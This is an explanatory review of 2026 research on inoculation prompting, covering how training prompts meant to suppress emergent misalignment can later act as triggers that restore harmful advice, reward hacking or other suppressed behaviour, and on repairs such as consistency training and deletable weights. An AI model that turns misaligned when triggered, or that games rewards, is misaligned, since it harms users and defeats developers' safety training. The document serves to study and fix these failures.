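If an instruction to be honest can trigger misbehaviour, a prompt's wording is a poor predictor of whether it will do so. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict this better. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, always with the "malicious" inoculation prompt. On average, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

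Some of the 48.1% could come from the model following that prompt's instruction to be malicious. Kwon and colleagues ran the untrained model under the same prompts for comparison. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts written to elicit emergent misalignment often failed to do so in models without harmful training, perhaps because those models refused. Instruction-following alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

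The researchers then tried 18 system prompts, including harmless job descriptions, requests for good or bad advice, and the inoculation prompt. For each prompt, they recorded the activation at the last token before the reply and calculated its cosine similarity to the average activation from the inoculated training examples. For comparison, they used a separate language model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to that of the inoculation prompt. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how often the unwanted behaviour returned. It also includes a second experiment, with 20 prompts, in which the suppressed behaviour was writing in capitals.

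| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Activations predicted the return of capitals much better than text did, perhaps because text similarity depends more on a prompt's subject than on its effect on the model. For example, an instruction not to write in capitals has the same subject as the inoculation prompt but means the opposite. A request to write like a town crier may lead to capitals without mentioning them.

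The comparison somewhat favours activations, because Kwon and colleagues reported the layer with the highest correlation and had no such choice with the text measure. They say they searched for that layer using a held-out set of prompts, which would limit the advantage but might not remove it.

The correlations also don't show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return. By the last token before a reply, the activation may already reflect what the model is about to write. Two prompts that both lead to malicious answers would then have similar activations even if the model used different components to produce those answers. This is a particular concern for capitals, where the best layers were near the output. Activation patching could help test for causation by inserting activations from a run with the inoculation prompt into a run without it, in both the trained and untrained models.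 If misalignment returned only in the trained model, the harmful training must have changed how later layers respond to the inserted activations.

Some evidence from other triggers suggests that triggers act through components the model already has. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues on models trained to switch language when a trigger appears. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. If conditional misalignment works similarly, a harmless-looking prompt and an open request for malice could activate the same later mechanism, and training would have added only a new way to activate it.

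### Training that leaves weaker triggers

Anthropic has reported much better results from inoculation. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in its production reinforcement learning, where the original problem was reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude. However, the tests did not restore the inoculation prompt, so they measured how much misbehaviour appeared by default, not how much a trigger could still bring out.

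The training itself may also have left weaker triggers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, but most of the experiments above used another model's replies. To test whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained each model to give false trivia answers, using either that model's own answers or another model's. They then restored the inoculation prompt, which was longer for DeepSeek and Qwen than for GPT-4.1, and asked the standard questions.

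| Model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6% misaligned | 21.6% misaligned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1% | 16.1% |

The benefit was large in DeepSeek and almost absent in Qwen. For a finer comparison, the researchers collected answers from five models and sorted them into five groups, from most to least likely according to the model being trained. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose between the most likely group and the fourth, from 0.2% to 8.7% in DeepSeek and from 2.7% to 15.8% in Qwen. This fits the account based on surprise. When the prompt doesn't fully explain the training answers, the weights still have to change to fit them, and the behaviour learned this way may become associated with the prompt.

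Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. In DeepSeek, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on another model's answers alone and 3.1% when the training data also included that model's reasoning traces. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning acts as a longer inoculation because it gives an innocent explanation for each false answer, for example that the user wants one.

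But reading the reasoning can explain only the last part of that fall, from 6.3% to 3.1%, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers. The 18.4% came from a separate run that limited answers to eight words, while the runs with reasoning required at least 20.

Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking may be less strongly associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is, which would make it easier to explain away. They did not test reinforcement learning, so they can't say which of these differences matters most. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a later study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

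### Training the model to ignore the trigger

If the developer knows the inoculation prompt, further training can target it directly. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, did this by making a model answer the same way with and without the prompt. They sampled about 200 replies y from an inoculated model without its inoculation prompt s, when it behaved well. They then put the prompt back and trained the model to give the same replies, minimising

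−log p(y | s, x)

This is the same loss as in inoculation, but y is now a good answer instead of a bad one.

They tested the repair on two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, which range from 8 to 32 billion parameters. After inoculated training on dangerous sports advice, the models gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt, but with it, 28.9–40.4% of their answers were misaligned. Consistency training brought that rate close to zero in all three models. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partly, so more training alone does not explain the improvement. Neither the ordinary instructions nor the harmless chats in the earlier experiments contained the trigger, which may be why neither removed the problem completely.

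The repair also worked when the prompt was worded differently. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other system prompts, including paraphrases and personas that implied the behaviour without naming it. For sports advice, misalignment was at most 3% under all the paraphrased and indirect prompts. It was at most 4% for medical advice and 2% for financial advice under every prompt except the most openly malicious one. Some of the misalignment under that prompt could be obedience to the prompt, and comparing the results with those of the untrained models would help to measure how much.

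These are strong results for a short round of training, but they don't show that the misaligned disposition is gone. The training may only have stopped these prompts, and others like them, from activating it. The tests varied the system prompt but not the format of the user's question, which was the cue in several of the mixing experiments. A harder test would use cues from the original harmful data, then measure how quickly the misbehaviour returned under further training.

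### Using a word that nobody else would type

Another approach is to choose a trigger that ordinary users will never produce. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added an invented word to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion parameters. A new word has no meaning to the model, so it can't account for bad behaviour in the training data. They therefore first trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by the word, in which AI systems may behave badly for research purposes. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word.

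With the special documents, the model gave risky answers to 21% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% without them. Average misalignment on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky answers further and did about as well on the other tests. The method also became less effective with more than 300 million tokens of documents, and it didn't work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters.

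The invented word did not contain the behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues tested system prompts that omitted the word but mentioned a related idea.

| System prompt mentions | Risky advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No special mode | 21% | 17% |
| A sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| A simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the control model scored 0% on the first measure and 2% on the second under all four prompts. After the fine-tuning, mentioning quarantine brought misalignment back to roughly the level of the model that had never seen the special documents. The model had apparently tied the behaviour to the idea the word stood for, which ordinary English words could also express.

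Other fixes change which examples carry the prompt, or replace the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples to the inoculated ones to narrow the set of triggers. It also aims to preserve useful traits, since a fixed training prompt can make both useful and harmful traits depend on the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* uses a LoRA adapter that already expresses the unwanted trait. The developer attaches the adapter during training and removes it afterwards, so there is no training prompt for a user to repeat. The paper reports fewer surprising triggers.

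A more direct solution is to keep the unwanted behaviour in weights that the developer can delete. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a method that applies the updates from flagged training examples to new parameters and deletes those parameters before release. If the separation works, no prompt can bring the behaviour back, because the weights that produced it have been deleted. But the developer has to flag the harmful examples, and any that go unnoticed would still change the rest of the model.
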